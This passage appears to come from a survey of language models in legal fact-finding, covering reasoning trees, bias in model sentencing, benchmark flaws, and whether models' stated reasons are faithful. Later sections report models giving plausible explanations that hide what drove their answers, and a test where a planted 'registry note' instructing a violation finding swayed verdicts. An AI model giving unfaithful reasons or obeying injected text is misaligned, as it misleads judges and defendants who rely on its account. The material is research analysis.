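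The case is also an awkward example for a proposal to make rules of experience visible. People could attack the reasoning in Peng's case because the court had made it public, so publicity did allow the "social supervision" that Shen and colleagues want. But their reminder is supposed to stop a judge from relying on a rule like this one, and stating the rule did not stop the judge in this case.

Publishing the rule may even have made it more accurate. Commentators blamed the case for discouraging people from helping strangers, and Shine reported, without giving figures, that significantly fewer people were helping. If innocent people stop helping because they fear a lawsuit, a larger share of those who still help will have caused the accident.

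### Questioning a written rule

Once somebody has written a rule down, a party can challenge it in three ways:

- **Truth.** Do people really behave like this, and how does anyone know?
- **Strength.** Do they always behave like this, or only usually or sometimes?
- **Fit.** Is there something about this case that makes it an exception?

In Toulmin's terms, these questions concern the backing, the qualifier and the rebuttal. Wigmore objected that writing down a rule only shifts the dispute to whether the rule is true. But that can be progress if the parties had not noticed they were relying on the rule.

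Another French case that Leclerc and colleagues used to train judges offers a good rule for testing these questions. Late one evening, someone stabbed a man in his flat. The victim named his neighbour, Mr Lambert, who lived a few floors below. When the police went to Lambert's home at 1 a.m., they found a wet floor and a just-used mop and bucket. The researchers charted this with the rule that mopping a floor at 1 a.m. is a sign of wanting to get rid of traces. They explained that people generally do housework during the day, and treated the mopping as strengthening the belief that Lambert had behaved like a guilty man.

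The belief that people usually do housework during the day is true enough, though people who work late may not. But it supports much less than the written rule. It shows only that mopping at 1 a.m. is unusual, and people who mop at odd hours have usually spilled something. The rule about removing traces would be stronger if it were limited to people who live near the scene of a recent stabbing, but hardly anyone has enough experience of such people to know what they usually do.

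The rule also fits this case badly. Lambert was very drunk that evening, which makes a spill more likely. The police tested with Bluestar, a chemical that can reveal blood even after cleaning, and found none. The mopping might still have been suspicious, but after these questions it looks like weak evidence.

Lambert told the police that he had not mopped the floor and that the mop was dry. The chart has a rule for this too: denying something that the police have observed makes a suspect's attitude "even more suspicious". Together, the two rules leave him no good answer. If he admits mopping, he was removing traces, and if he denies it, he is hiding something. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and the problem appears only when someone reads them side by side. (A criminal court convicted Lambert, but the appeal court acquitted him.)

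A judge who reads a tree also has to ask whether the law allows her to use each rule, because a rule can be true, strong and a good fit and still be forbidden. Even if people with previous convictions for theft are more likely to steal, some legal systems restrict the use of those convictions to prove a new theft, partly so that courts judge people on what they did this time.

### The rule on paper and the rule at work

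The most serious objection to writing rules down is that the written rule may not be the one the judge relied on. A judge who distrusts chambermaids can write that people who delete their messages usually have something to hide, which will survive a challenge more easily than "chambermaids steal". The tree then contains a respectable argument that hides her real reason.

The Thompson case may be an example. The appeal judges described the dead husband as "the only person who in this case excites any sympathy". If disapproval of Thompson's adultery influenced the courts, arguing about whether older women dominate younger men would not address that influence.

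An experiment with 31 American federal judges provides better evidence. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave them an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether to uphold his conviction. Some judges read that he was remorseful and had later worked for reconciliation, while others read that he was unrepentant and had mocked the court. This difference should not have affected the legal question. The researchers also varied whether a precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction.

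*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the experiment with a language model and compared the results. When precedent favoured upholding the conviction, all the judges upheld it for the unrepentant defendant, but only 40 percent did so for the remorseful one. Yet none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and 61 percent mentioned precedent. The percentages are rough because the 31 judges were spread across four versions of the case. Posner and Saran note that a judge might have taken remorse as a sign of the defendant's intent, which would make it legally relevant. A judge who did so could have written that down, but the reasons gave no sign of it.

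These judges were giving legal reasons rather than rules of experience, but the same thing could happen with either. (A later section covers other experiments on how judges justify decisions.) Writing rules down still makes it somewhat harder for a judge to hide her real reason, because she has to find a respectable rule that fits the evidence, and she may not always find one. But a written rule cannot show that she used it sincerely.

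### Whose experience does a model have?

When a language model writes the rules for a tree, they come from neither the judge nor a witness. Shen and colleagues suggest that large models have "social experience" embedded in them. They infer this because smaller models scored no higher than large general-purpose ones at writing rules, even after training on the task. But a model has learned about hotel work, or about witnesses losing their nerve, only from text.

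Text is an uneven record of how people behave. A stranger who helps someone up at a bus stop rarely makes the news unless he ends up in court. After 2007, a great deal of Chinese text described people who regretted helping, and very little mentioned the many whose help led to no trouble. A model that learned from this text could easily overestimate how often helping leads to trouble. It might also learn a widely repeated claim about a case that later turns out to be doubtful, such as the claim that Peng was innocent.

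Shen and colleagues try to add other perspectives by having the model play a lawyer, a police officer and a member of the public, and then a judge who combines their comments. This may catch some mistakes, but because all the roles draw on the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have led different lives.

Posner and Saran argue that training a model on published opinions would be unlikely to teach it to consider sympathy, because the judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy. A model could learn from such opinions how judges justify their decisions without learning everything that influences those decisions.

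### When an irrelevant detail changes the sentence

A model may still be prejudiced. In the largest test, *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started with 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments and produced 177,100 versions of the facts by changing one detail at a time, such as making a male defendant female or moving the case to a higher court. They varied 65 characteristics of defendants, victims, lawyers, judges and proceedings, and left out crimes for which a characteristic could be legally relevant. They then asked 16 models to act as the judge and pass sentence.

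The main analysis covered 15 of the models, with their randomness set to the minimum. Changing a detail of the case changed the sentence 15 to 18 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures). Some of this was noise, since a model may answer the same question differently even at this setting. To separate bias from noise, Hu and colleagues compared versions of the same case to see whether a detail consistently raised or lowered sentences. They tested 96 such changes for each model. At a significance threshold of 10 percent, about ten would appear to matter by chance, so they counted a model as biased only if the number was clearly higher than chance would explain, which was true of 14 of the 15 models.

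Many of these biases resembled those found in earlier studies of human courts. Women generally received shorter sentences where the defendant's sex had an effect, and defendants registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones where household registration did. But the models' sentences were also affected by details that Chinese judgments seldom record, such as sexual orientation, so the models probably did not learn all their biases from court documents.

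The level of the court was among the details with the most widespread effect. Hu and colleagues had suggested that this might happen because higher courts usually try more serious cases, so a model could learn to associate them with longer sentences. But when the facts of the crime are the same, the level of the court is no reason to give a defendant a longer sentence, even if "higher courts impose longer sentences" is true as a rule of experience. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits along with their standards.

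The models' sentences were also inaccurate, differing from the real ones by about 65 months on average. Hu and colleagues published the work in July 2025, and most of the models they tested were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not have significantly fewer problems. Newer and larger models in this group were no less biased, but the group includes no models from the past year and a half.

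### When the model ignores sympathy

The war crimes experiment gave a more favourable result. Posner and Saran ran the appeal 100 times with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. When precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time for the remorseful defendant and in 24 of 25 runs for the unrepentant one. It mentioned precedent in 99 percent of its reasons. When the researchers told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take this into account, it often mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant.

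The comparison has limits. The judges could read the full trial judgment and precedent, but these were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from summaries it had written. Also, 100 runs of one model show how stable that model is, so they aren't equivalent to answers from 100 people.

In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to an ordinary car accident. Kansas limited the injured woman's damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, while Nebraska would allow her the full $750,000. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case in an earlier experiment did so 52 percent of the time.

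This time, sympathy had no significant effect on the judges either. They seemed to dislike the limit on damages, applying it in 31 percent of cases although the law called for it in 46 percent. In half the versions, the legal test was to find the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, so the "correct" answer was open to argument. Posner and Saran accept that some of the judges' apparent errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion under this test. They also found that GPT-4o avoided the limit in much the same way as the judges, so the outcome could still affect its decisions even though sympathy for the defendant did not.

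These results may differ from those of Hu and colleagues because the studies gave the models different tasks. In the two American experiments, the facts were settled and the model chose between two answers, with legal materials that pointed to one of them. A prison sentence is a number within a wide range, so an irrelevant detail can more easily change it. This explanation is only a guess, because the models also differed and nobody has run both kinds of test on the same ones.

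None of the three studies asked a model to find facts, but choosing a rule of experience seems closer to sentencing than to following precedent. No earlier decision establishes what four text messages prove about a 19-year-old, and a model writing a rule for that step can choose among many that sound reasonable. An irrelevant detail, such as where she comes from, could affect which one it chooses. Researchers could test this by giving a model two versions of Ms Caro's file that differ only in that detail and comparing the rules it writes.

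## How language models build the tree, and how accurately

To build a reasoning tree, a language model has to pick the evidence out of a long text, decide which finding each item supports, and state the belief that justifies each step. Shen and colleagues built a benchmark for this task, a fixed set of test cases with reference answers for scoring models. Their results seem to be the only published measurements of how accurately models build these trees.

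### Three tasks

The model receives a written description of a criminal case and works through three tasks:

1. **Findings.** It copies out the passages that state intermediate findings, then writes the ultimate fact itself.
2. **Evidence and links.** It copies out the sentences that contain evidence. It then takes an item of evidence together with a finding and answers whether the first supports the second. A "yes" becomes a link.
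3. **Rules of experience.** For each link, it answers whether the step depends on experience and, if so, writes the rule.

In Ms Caro's case, the first task might produce the finding that she deleted messages. The second would link the police report to that finding, and the third would supply the rule about 19-year-olds and their phones.

Findings and evidence are easy to confuse. In one of the paper's illustrations, a sentence about Edith Thompson's age and marriage is an intermediate finding, and in the next illustration the same sentence is evidence. This may be a copying mistake, but judgments often state a witness's testimony as fact, and such a sentence could reasonably go in either category.

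### The cases and the reference trees

The 453 cases come from China Judgments Online, an official website that publishes court decisions. Shen and colleagues chose them from "guiding" and "typical" cases, which Chinese courts present as examples, so their reasons are probably clearer than those in an ordinary judgment. They used 253 cases for training models, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing. Test cases average about 14,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and five or six findings.

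Forty-five law students labeled the cases for $7.50 an hour, but the two versions of the paper differ on how. In the March 2025 preprint, Shen and colleagues say a language model drafted every finding, link and rule, and students corrected the drafts. In the version that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published that July, they say the model drafted mainly the rules of experience, and people labeled the test cases entirely by hand. But one passage in the ACL version describes students starting from a model's findings, evidence and links.

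A student who sees a model's draft of the tree may accept a link that he would not have drawn himself. Models similar to the one that produced the drafts would then score too well. Shen and colleagues write that the drafts saved time and caused no omissions, but they report no comparison with trees that students drew from scratch.

The students also worked fast. Labeling a case took 55 minutes on average, and checking it took another 20. A case has about 73 findings, items of evidence and rules, so the students spent about 45 seconds labeling each one, including the time to read the case.

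According to the paper, two students labeled each case and a third checked the result. But the reported total of 566.25 hours is exactly 453 cases at 75 minutes each, which is enough for only one student to label each case and one to check it. The paper also reports correlations above 0.93 between labelers. A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, but Shen and colleagues do not explain how they turned the trees into numbers. In a separate check of only fifteen samples, 95 percent of reviewers' answers rated the labels correct.

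The paper also gives a total of 16,414 rules of experience, but the figures for the three groups of cases add up to 15,863. The ACL version repeats this mismatch, though the totals for findings and evidence do add up. The tuning cases are also oddly simple, averaging 15 items of evidence against 36 in the training cases, although Shen and colleagues write that they divided these cases at random. Neither oddity changes the test scores, but both are reasons not to read much into small differences between models.

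### The agent's loop

Shen and colleagues compared ordinary models with their own agent, a program in which a language model chooses a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. Their agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024.

To find the evidence, for example, the agent first calls an extraction tool, a prompt that describes what evidence looks like, where it tends to appear in the text and how to format the answer. The agent then calls one or two tools that supply knowledge. One searches a database for similar labeled sentences. If most of these are labeled as evidence, the model is more likely to keep its own candidates. Another supplies legal definitions and examples.

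A reflection tool then compares the draft with this material and corrects it. The agent repeats the cycle until the model judges the answer good enough and calls a tool that ends the task.

As it works, the agent can also call the role-played review by a lawyer, a police officer, a member of the public and a judge. Another tool labels the tone of a finding as positive, negative or neutral. These labels could help to remove loaded wording, but a neutrally worded finding may still depend on a prejudiced rule.

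### What the scores measure

Findings and rules of experience get a ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap commonly used to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the model's text shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing for gaps. Each version balances the share of the model's text that appears in the reference against the share of the reference that appears in the model's text.

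Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. Suppose the reference finding is "Ms Caro deleted messages from her phone". If a model writes "Ms Caro never deleted messages from her phone", the sentence contradicts the reference but scores 93 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, because the two share seven words. "The suspect erased her texts" is right but scores only 17, because the only shared word is "her".

ROUGE also cannot measure whether a rule of experience is true or suits the case. For example, no court should use the rule that older women tend to dominate, but if that is the reference rule, a model that repeats it word for word gets a perfect score.

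The benchmark scores links by precision, the share of the model's links that are also in the reference tree, and recall, the share of the reference links that the model drew. In this part, the model attaches evidence to the reference findings rather than its own, so mistakes in the first task do not carry over.

The overall score is harder to interpret. The formula matches each link the model draws to the most similar link in the reference tree. It scores how closely the link's two ends match those of the reference link, adds a score for the rule of experience, and divides the total by the number of links in whichever tree has more. Each of the two parts can reach 1, so under the formula as printed, a perfect tree would score 200 on the paper's scale, not 100.

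The formula also does little to penalize a model for drawing too many links. Several links can match the same reference link, and each match adds to the score, so the overall score can be high even when most of the reasoning is missing. If the reference tree had 100 links, for example, a model could get nearly full marks by drawing one of them correctly and repeating it 99 times in slightly different words.

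Legal reasoning can also be scored issue by issue. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) turns judgments into trees of legal issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each, and uses them as marking schemes. In a claim on an accident insurance policy, for example, one issue is whether the death had an external cause such as choking. A model can get credit for reaching the court's conclusion in different words. However, this method assumes that the court was right, and someone still has to decide whether the model's text reaches the same conclusion.

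### The results

The table shows the scores of the agent and some of the models on the 100 test cases. "Findings" and "Rules" are ROUGE-1 scores. LexiLaw is a small Chinese legal model that Shen and colleagues trained further on their own cases.

| System | Findings | Link precision (%) | Link recall (%) | Rules | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, running on GPT-4o-mini | 32.99 | 10.38 | 40.73 | 30.92 | 31.50 |
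| Qwen-max | 25.01 | 12.28 | 15.90 | 27.84 | 30.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.47 | 10.74 | 19.10 | 31.61 | 30.35 |
| GPT-4o | 29.86 | 9.72 | 19.84 | 28.71 | 25.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 28.98 | 4.48 | 13.04 | 27.60 | 24.69 |
| Claude 3.5 | 28.69 | 2.94 | 4.79 | 19.89 | 23.92 |
| LexiLaw, with further training | 29.91 | 8.87 | 27.09 | 19.37 | 23.46 |

The agent has the highest overall score, but it leads Qwen-max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by only 0.56 points. Shen and colleagues give no margin of error, so the lead may be due to chance.

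The link scores are more informative. Suppose the reference trees contain 100 links. With a recall of 40.73 percent, the agent draws about 41 of them. Since its precision is 10.38 percent, these 41 are only about a tenth of all the links it draws, and the total is

40.73 / 0.1038 ≈ 392.

About 351 of the agent's links are therefore not in the reference trees, and it misses 59 links that are. Some of the 351 may be reasonable links that the students left out. But Shen and colleagues observed that every system tended to attach evidence to findings whether or not it supported them. If the reference is right, a judge given such a tree would have to reject almost nine links for each one she kept.

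By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini without the loop of tools would draw about 291 links, of which 13 would match. The loop improved on this, tripling the number of correct links while increasing the total by about a third. Qwen-max drew fewer links, about 129, of which 16 matched.

These scores have no human baseline. Two law students who labeled the same case separately would probably write their rules in different words, so their trees might also overlap by much less than 100 percent. Without that figure, it's hard to know how far a score of 31 for rules of experience falls short of a competent person's. (At least one row of the full results also contains an error. A trained version of a small Qwen model has a higher ROUGE-L than ROUGE-1 for its rules, which is mathematically impossible.)

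### A small subset and some typical mistakes

Shen and colleagues ran further comparisons on a tenth of the test set, apparently ten cases. GPT-4o scored 32.52 overall with an ordinary prompt and 36.52 with three worked examples added, nearly matching the 36.62 scored by the agent running on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o did so without the agent's tools, review or reflection.

Ten cases are too few to rank the systems. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o scored nearly seven points higher on these ten than on all 100. That difference, due to the choice of cases, is about twelve times the agent's lead over Qwen-max.

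Results on the subset suggest that newer models that reason at length before answering may be better at links. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which do this, outperformed the models from the same companies that do not. On the measure that combines precision and recall, o1 scored 11.45 against 5.12 for GPT-4o. Both reasoning models scored lower on rules of experience, possibly because they used different words from the reference.

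Shen and colleagues also removed the agent's tools one at a time. Without the role-played review, the combined score for links fell from 13.83 to 10.69, but the score for rules of experience was almost unchanged, at 31.94 against 31.92. So on these ten cases, having the model play a police officer or a member of the public did not bring its rules closer to the reference.

The ACL version describes some of the agent's mistakes. In a homicide case, the agent listed the defendant's surrender to the police as an intermediate finding, although Shen and colleagues considered it irrelevant to whether he had committed the crime. Elsewhere it copied an analysis of several witnesses' testimony and labeled it as evidence. It also sometimes described the step from the evidence to the finding when it should have stated a general rule. It did better on a typical drunk-driving case, where its rule closely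 matched the reference.

### Rebuilding a judgment that already exists

The case descriptions come from published judgments, which is why they contained the analysis that the agent mistook for evidence. Courts write judgments after deciding which witnesses to believe and what happened, so the intermediate findings that a model copies out are often the court's own conclusions.

In one example in the paper, from the American case of Daryl Atkins, the description states that the jury found another man's version of events more credible and convicted Atkins of capital murder. The model's tree lists the jury's view of the two accounts as evidence and the conviction as a finding. It restates a verdict and its explanation, so the model did not have to weigh the two accounts itself.

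A judge with a pending case works from a file of raw statements that may contradict one another and documents that turn out not to matter. A published judgment leaves much of this out. If the court ignored a witness who might have cleared the defendant, and did not mention him in the judgment, no model could include him in a tree built from that judgment.

Irrelevant material can also make models less accurate. In *LegalGraphRAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the facts of a case and some relevant legal documents and asked it to name the charge. It was right 42.8 percent of the time. When they added six documents that looked legally plausible but had no bearing on the case, accuracy fell to 29.8 percent. Their test concerned applying the law to settled facts, but a model that reads an unsorted case file could have the same trouble.

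*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for work in Korean courts, comes closer to the judge's position. In one of its tasks, a new case has just arrived, and the model has to describe the evidence the parties have submitted, such as contracts, receipts and access records, and explain what each item is meant to prove. No judgment exists yet, so the model cannot copy the answer from one.

### Going through the offence element by element

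Most of the models that Shen and colleagues tested date from 2024. Current ones would probably do better, but there seem to be no published scores for them on the same cases. The best evidence of progress comes from a different test in *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with audio, images and text. A system has to name the charge, the type of outcome and the sentence, and give its reasons, without seeing the court's decision.

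Tu and colleagues also built JusticeAgent, a system that organises the evidence around the elements of the offence, which are the points the prosecution must prove. For theft, the elements might be that Ms Caro took the watch, that it belonged to someone else and that she meant to keep it. Shen and colleagues dropped the level for these elements from their working tree.

Each element starts with the status "open". A separate agent looks for evidence on it and returns a finding that cites the evidence. The element then becomes "found" or, if the evidence is missing, "unestablished". An agent playing the judge starts work only when no element is open. It may use only the facts in these findings and must cite a finding for every element of the charge. If a draft breaks these rules, the system rewrites it.

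The "unestablished" status would matter in Ms Caro's case because nobody found the watch. A plain tree could still link her deleted messages directly to her guilt, but JusticeAgent would have to search separately for evidence that she took the watch, and could record that there was not enough.

JusticeAgent also treats experience differently. It stores lessons from earlier runs, including how courts have responded to similar circumstances. A separate check then judges whether each lesson worked in the step where the system used it, without seeing the score for the whole case. The system keeps a lesson only once it has enough evidence that the lesson is reliable. After two failures it postpones the decision, but after seventeen failures in twenty uses it rewrites the lesson. Shen and colleagues' agent has no such record of how often a rule of experience turned out to be right. (Many of JusticeAgent's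 lessons are about what courts do, though, and a habit of the courts can be unfair.)

Tu and colleagues tested the systems on 128 of their cases. Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, named the right charge in 47.7 percent of them by itself and in 78.9 percent as part of JusticeAgent. The researchers also averaged the scores for the charge, its broader family, the type of outcome and the exact sentence. Removing the element graph lowered this average from 80.9 to 70.7.

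The graph also seems to have kept the system closer to the evidence. For each case, lawyers had written two judgments to compare with the court's real decision, one that argued from unsupported grounds and one that applied the statute rigidly. The system's outcome was closest to the unsupported judgment in 17 of the 128 cases without the graph and in seven with it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a stronger model, did even better without any of this. It named the right charge in 89.1 percent of cases, and its outcome was closest to the unsupported judgment only once. Better models may therefore rely less on an explicit structure to reach the right result, although a judge might still want one to check the result.

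These scores don't measure how accurate the links are, because Tu and colleagues constrain the reasoning but score only the outcomes. A system could name the right charge while citing the wrong evidence for an element. The recordings were also public. The researchers changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes, but a model might have learned about some of the cases from news reports.

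### Rewarding explicit steps

Training can also make a model write out its steps. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this with a system called SyLeR in *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025). A syllogism draws a conclusion from a general premise and a particular one, which in law are usually a legal rule and the facts of the case.

SyLeR first retrieves a statute and three earlier cases under it, and uses them to write the legal premise. To train it, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten sample syllogisms for each question, working backwards from the known answer. They then trained the model further by trial and error. An answer that was not in the form of a syllogism received no reward. Otherwise, the reward depended on how similar the legal premise was to the retrieved law, the factual premise to the question, and the conclusion to the reference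 answer.

SyLeR reached a ROUGE-L of 29.56 on questions from China's legal qualification exam, against 27.09 for the best competing method. Zhang and colleagues write that ROUGE cannot adequately assess logic or legal validity, but they use it both to train the model and to score it. Human raters gave SyLeR's answers an average of 4.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 4.26 for a model trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The gain was 0.54 points for the quality of the explanation and 0.24 for correctness.

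Rewarding a model for the right format can therefore produce answers that readers find clearer. It does not teach the model to find facts, because SyLeR takes the facts from the question. The sample syllogisms also justify answers that GPT-4o already had, and they do not establish whether such steps reflect the real causes of an answer.

### Checking a tree by machine

Many systems rely on another language model to check the output, as Shen and colleagues do with their role-played review. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested how reliable these checks are. They planted faults in copies of argument graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts. In some copies they deleted a required field, gave two items the same label or made a link point to an item that did not exist. In others they created a circle in which a statement ends up supporting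 itself.

The reviewer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught nearly all the planted faults. But it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and in 6.2 percent of cases it gave a different verdict when shown the same graph again. It did worse on graphs with exceptions, and one of its mistakes was to treat an exception that blocks an argument as a reason in favour of it. In Ms Caro's case, a reviewer with this weakness might treat "she used another messaging app" as support for the claim that she deleted messages.

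A program with fixed rules can detect all four kinds of fault without these errors, in about a thousandth of the time. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend running exact checks first. If the graph follows a formal logic, software can then work out whether its main claim survives the attacks on it. Language models would judge only what these methods cannot decide, and people would settle the remaining doubts.

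Some of the exact checks would suit a reasoning tree. A program could confirm that every sentence labeled as evidence appears in the case file, that every link connects two existing items, and that no finding supports itself. But it could not determine whether the police report is good evidence that Ms Caro deleted messages, and most of the agent's surplus links came from decisions of this kind.

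Rules of experience are especially hard to check because they are free text. When Bąba and Chudziak had a model fill in graphs, it made no mistakes in fields with a fixed list of permitted values. In the one field without such a list, meant for the type of argument, it entered invalid values in 24 of the 112 graphs. A program could check whether a rule has one of a few permitted labels, such as "scientific finding" or "common belief", but not whether the label is right.

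These graphs had three to ten items. A tree in Shen and colleagues' test set has about 45 findings and items of evidence, not counting the rules. Bąba and Chudziak cite earlier research in which models got worse at reasoning about graphs as the graphs grew, so a model reviewing a full tree might miss more faults.

### From the case file to the evidence

The evidence must be extracted from the file before it can be linked. *CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this extraction for the forensic institute of the civil police in Brazil's Federal District. The system runs on the institute's own computers and asks a separate question for each piece of information in each document, so extracting ten items from each of 2,000 reports would take 20,000 questions.

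For each question, CHARLIE searches for relevant passages, extracts the answer and stores it with a link to the source document. If it finds no answer, it records that, so that the model does not guess. The institute has used it for four years of annual reports on traffic accidents. A yearly collection contains about 2,000 forensic reports. Analysts review the output before using it.

A judge could use links like these to check the lowest level of a tree against the original documents. But CHARLIE extracts information; it does not reason from evidence to findings. Carneiro and colleagues give no accuracy figures, and they warn that the search can miss a passage, so an answer recorded as missing may be in the file.

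*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) examined six forensic reports on the contents of phones, which Gemini, Llama and Qwen models wrote under instructions to stay within the evidence. Of the 612 separate claims, 424 had support in the evidence, 163 had none, and four contradicted it. The other 21 were overstated or incomplete, or fell outside the assessment.

In one of the two cases, all three models reported all 27 facts that the evidence established. In the other, the evidence contained no facts that belonged in a report, but the models still wrote findings. Much of the error came from additions, as with the links in Shen and colleagues' test. A reader can find an unsupported claim only by checking it against the file.

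## Whether the tree shows what the system relied on

Suppose someone has checked Ms Caro's tree against the file and found that all the evidence is there and every link is reasonable. The tree might still not show why the system returned "guilty", because that depends on what happened inside the system, which nobody can learn just by reading the tree.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, plausible if it convinces the reader, and correct if what it says about the case is true and supports the right conclusion. It can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

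Suppose Ms Caro is innocent, but the system finds her guilty because the file records that she was born abroad. If it writes "foreigners steal", the explanation is faithful, but wrong, and should convince nobody. If it cites the deleted messages and the web pages instead, the explanation is plausible, but neither faithful nor correct.

Suppose Mr Lambert, who mopped his floor at 1 a.m., really had spilled a drink, and the system's tree gives this as the reason to clear him. A judge might find the story far-fetched, and the system might have cleared him only because the file named a famous defence lawyer. The explanation would then be correct, but neither plausible nor faithful.

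*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) sets four requirements for a faithful explanation. Each stated step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated steps, and the explanation must include every important cause. The steps must also meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, so this last requirement fits better under correctness.

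A faithful explanation doesn't have to describe every calculation. Ms Caro's tree could leave out millions of them and still be faithful, but it would not be faithful if her birthplace decided the verdict and the tree left that out.

### Why written reasons can differ from the cause

A language model turns the text it receives into numbers, transforms them through many layers of calculation, and generates the next word or piece of a word. It generates the reasons for its answer in the same way. It has learned from human writing what the reasons for a conviction look like, so it can produce them whatever caused its answer, and nothing in this process checks them against the calculations behind that answer.

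Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves the answer, because later words can build on earlier ones. But the working can leave out important causes of the answer.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced the calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

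In another example, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its written derivation ended in 4, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit. Similarly, if a police summary in a case file called Ms Caro "the thief", a model could start from the conclusion that she was guilty and then choose findings to support it.

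Researchers often overlook this problem. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and 217 of them relied on the written working as an account of what the model had done. Three of the 13 papers on law and finance did so.

### Tests on legal tasks

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the law they cite. It gave openly available models the facts of a case and asked whether a particular legal provision applied or had been violated, then asked about the same facts under an unrelated provision.

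In one of the paper's illustrations, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. This may violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but it has little to do with Article 3, which prohibits torture. A model that takes the article into account should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

The researchers told the models to name the law they relied on, and the models named the right one in 67 to 100 percent of their answers. But on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, swapping the law changed the verdict only 30 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model and the test. For the Supreme Court cases, the researchers swapped the area of law instead of a specific provision. Swapping the contractual obligation in the confidentiality agreement cases changed the verdict 43 to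 50 percent of the time.

Some of these verdicts should have stayed the same, because the right answer to both questions was "no". Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the right answers differed. There were only 12 such cases among the 30 confidentiality agreements, and the verdict changed in 50 to 67 percent of those 12.

This might seem to show that the models often ignored the obligation they cited, but ordinary mistakes could produce the same figures. The models answered 58 to 77 percent of the contract questions correctly. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time and its mistakes on the two questions are unrelated. Its verdicts will then differ whenever it gets both questions right or both wrong, which is

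0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

or 58 percent of the time. So a model could take every obligation into account, misjudge some of them, and still score within the observed range.

The researchers also measured how often verdicts changed for no good reason. When they only reworded the question in European cases, five models changed 14 to 23 percent of their verdicts. When they swapped the article, the models changed 31 to 59 percent of their verdicts. The article therefore had some influence, but part of the change was noise.

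Finally, they added a fake "registry note" to the facts, with an instruction to find a violation. The five models then found a violation in 73 to 96 percent of cases. They would have done so in many of these without the note, but it changed 19 to 41 percent of their verdicts. A party who slipped such a note into an exhibit could influence the outcome, and a tree that cited only the facts and the article would not show the note's influence.

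In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) altered the models' reasoning instead of the question. They started a model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer, let the model continue, and compared the result with its normal output. They counted an output as faithful if the flawed argument changed the model's reasoning or answer, and if the reasoning led consistently to the answer both with and without that argument. The model could change its position partway through if it explained why.

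Across 12 open models, 70 percent of outputs on multiple-choice legal questions were faithful, compared with 50 percent over all seven tasks and 24 percent for writing code. Individual models ranged from 40 to 91 percent on the legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that the rate is higher for law because legal questions often allow several defensible arguments, so a model can follow the planted one without contradicting itself.

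A high score is only partly reassuring for a court, because a model that follows a flawed argument to the wrong verdict counts as faithful. Under the definition as printed, a model that identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer does not count as faithful, because its answer has not changed.

Han and colleagues also found no clear relationship between accuracy and faithfulness once they allowed for differences between models and tasks. Training seemed to matter more. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for the right final answer, with little regard for how it got there. Adding this training after a model had learned from worked examples lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60 to 46 percent in one small model and from 61 to 51 percent in another.

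### Hints that models use but do not mention

Outside law, researchers have more often tested whether a model mentions something that influenced it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, with examples where the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that the models often picked B for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models justified the chosen answer in their explanations but never mentioned its position.

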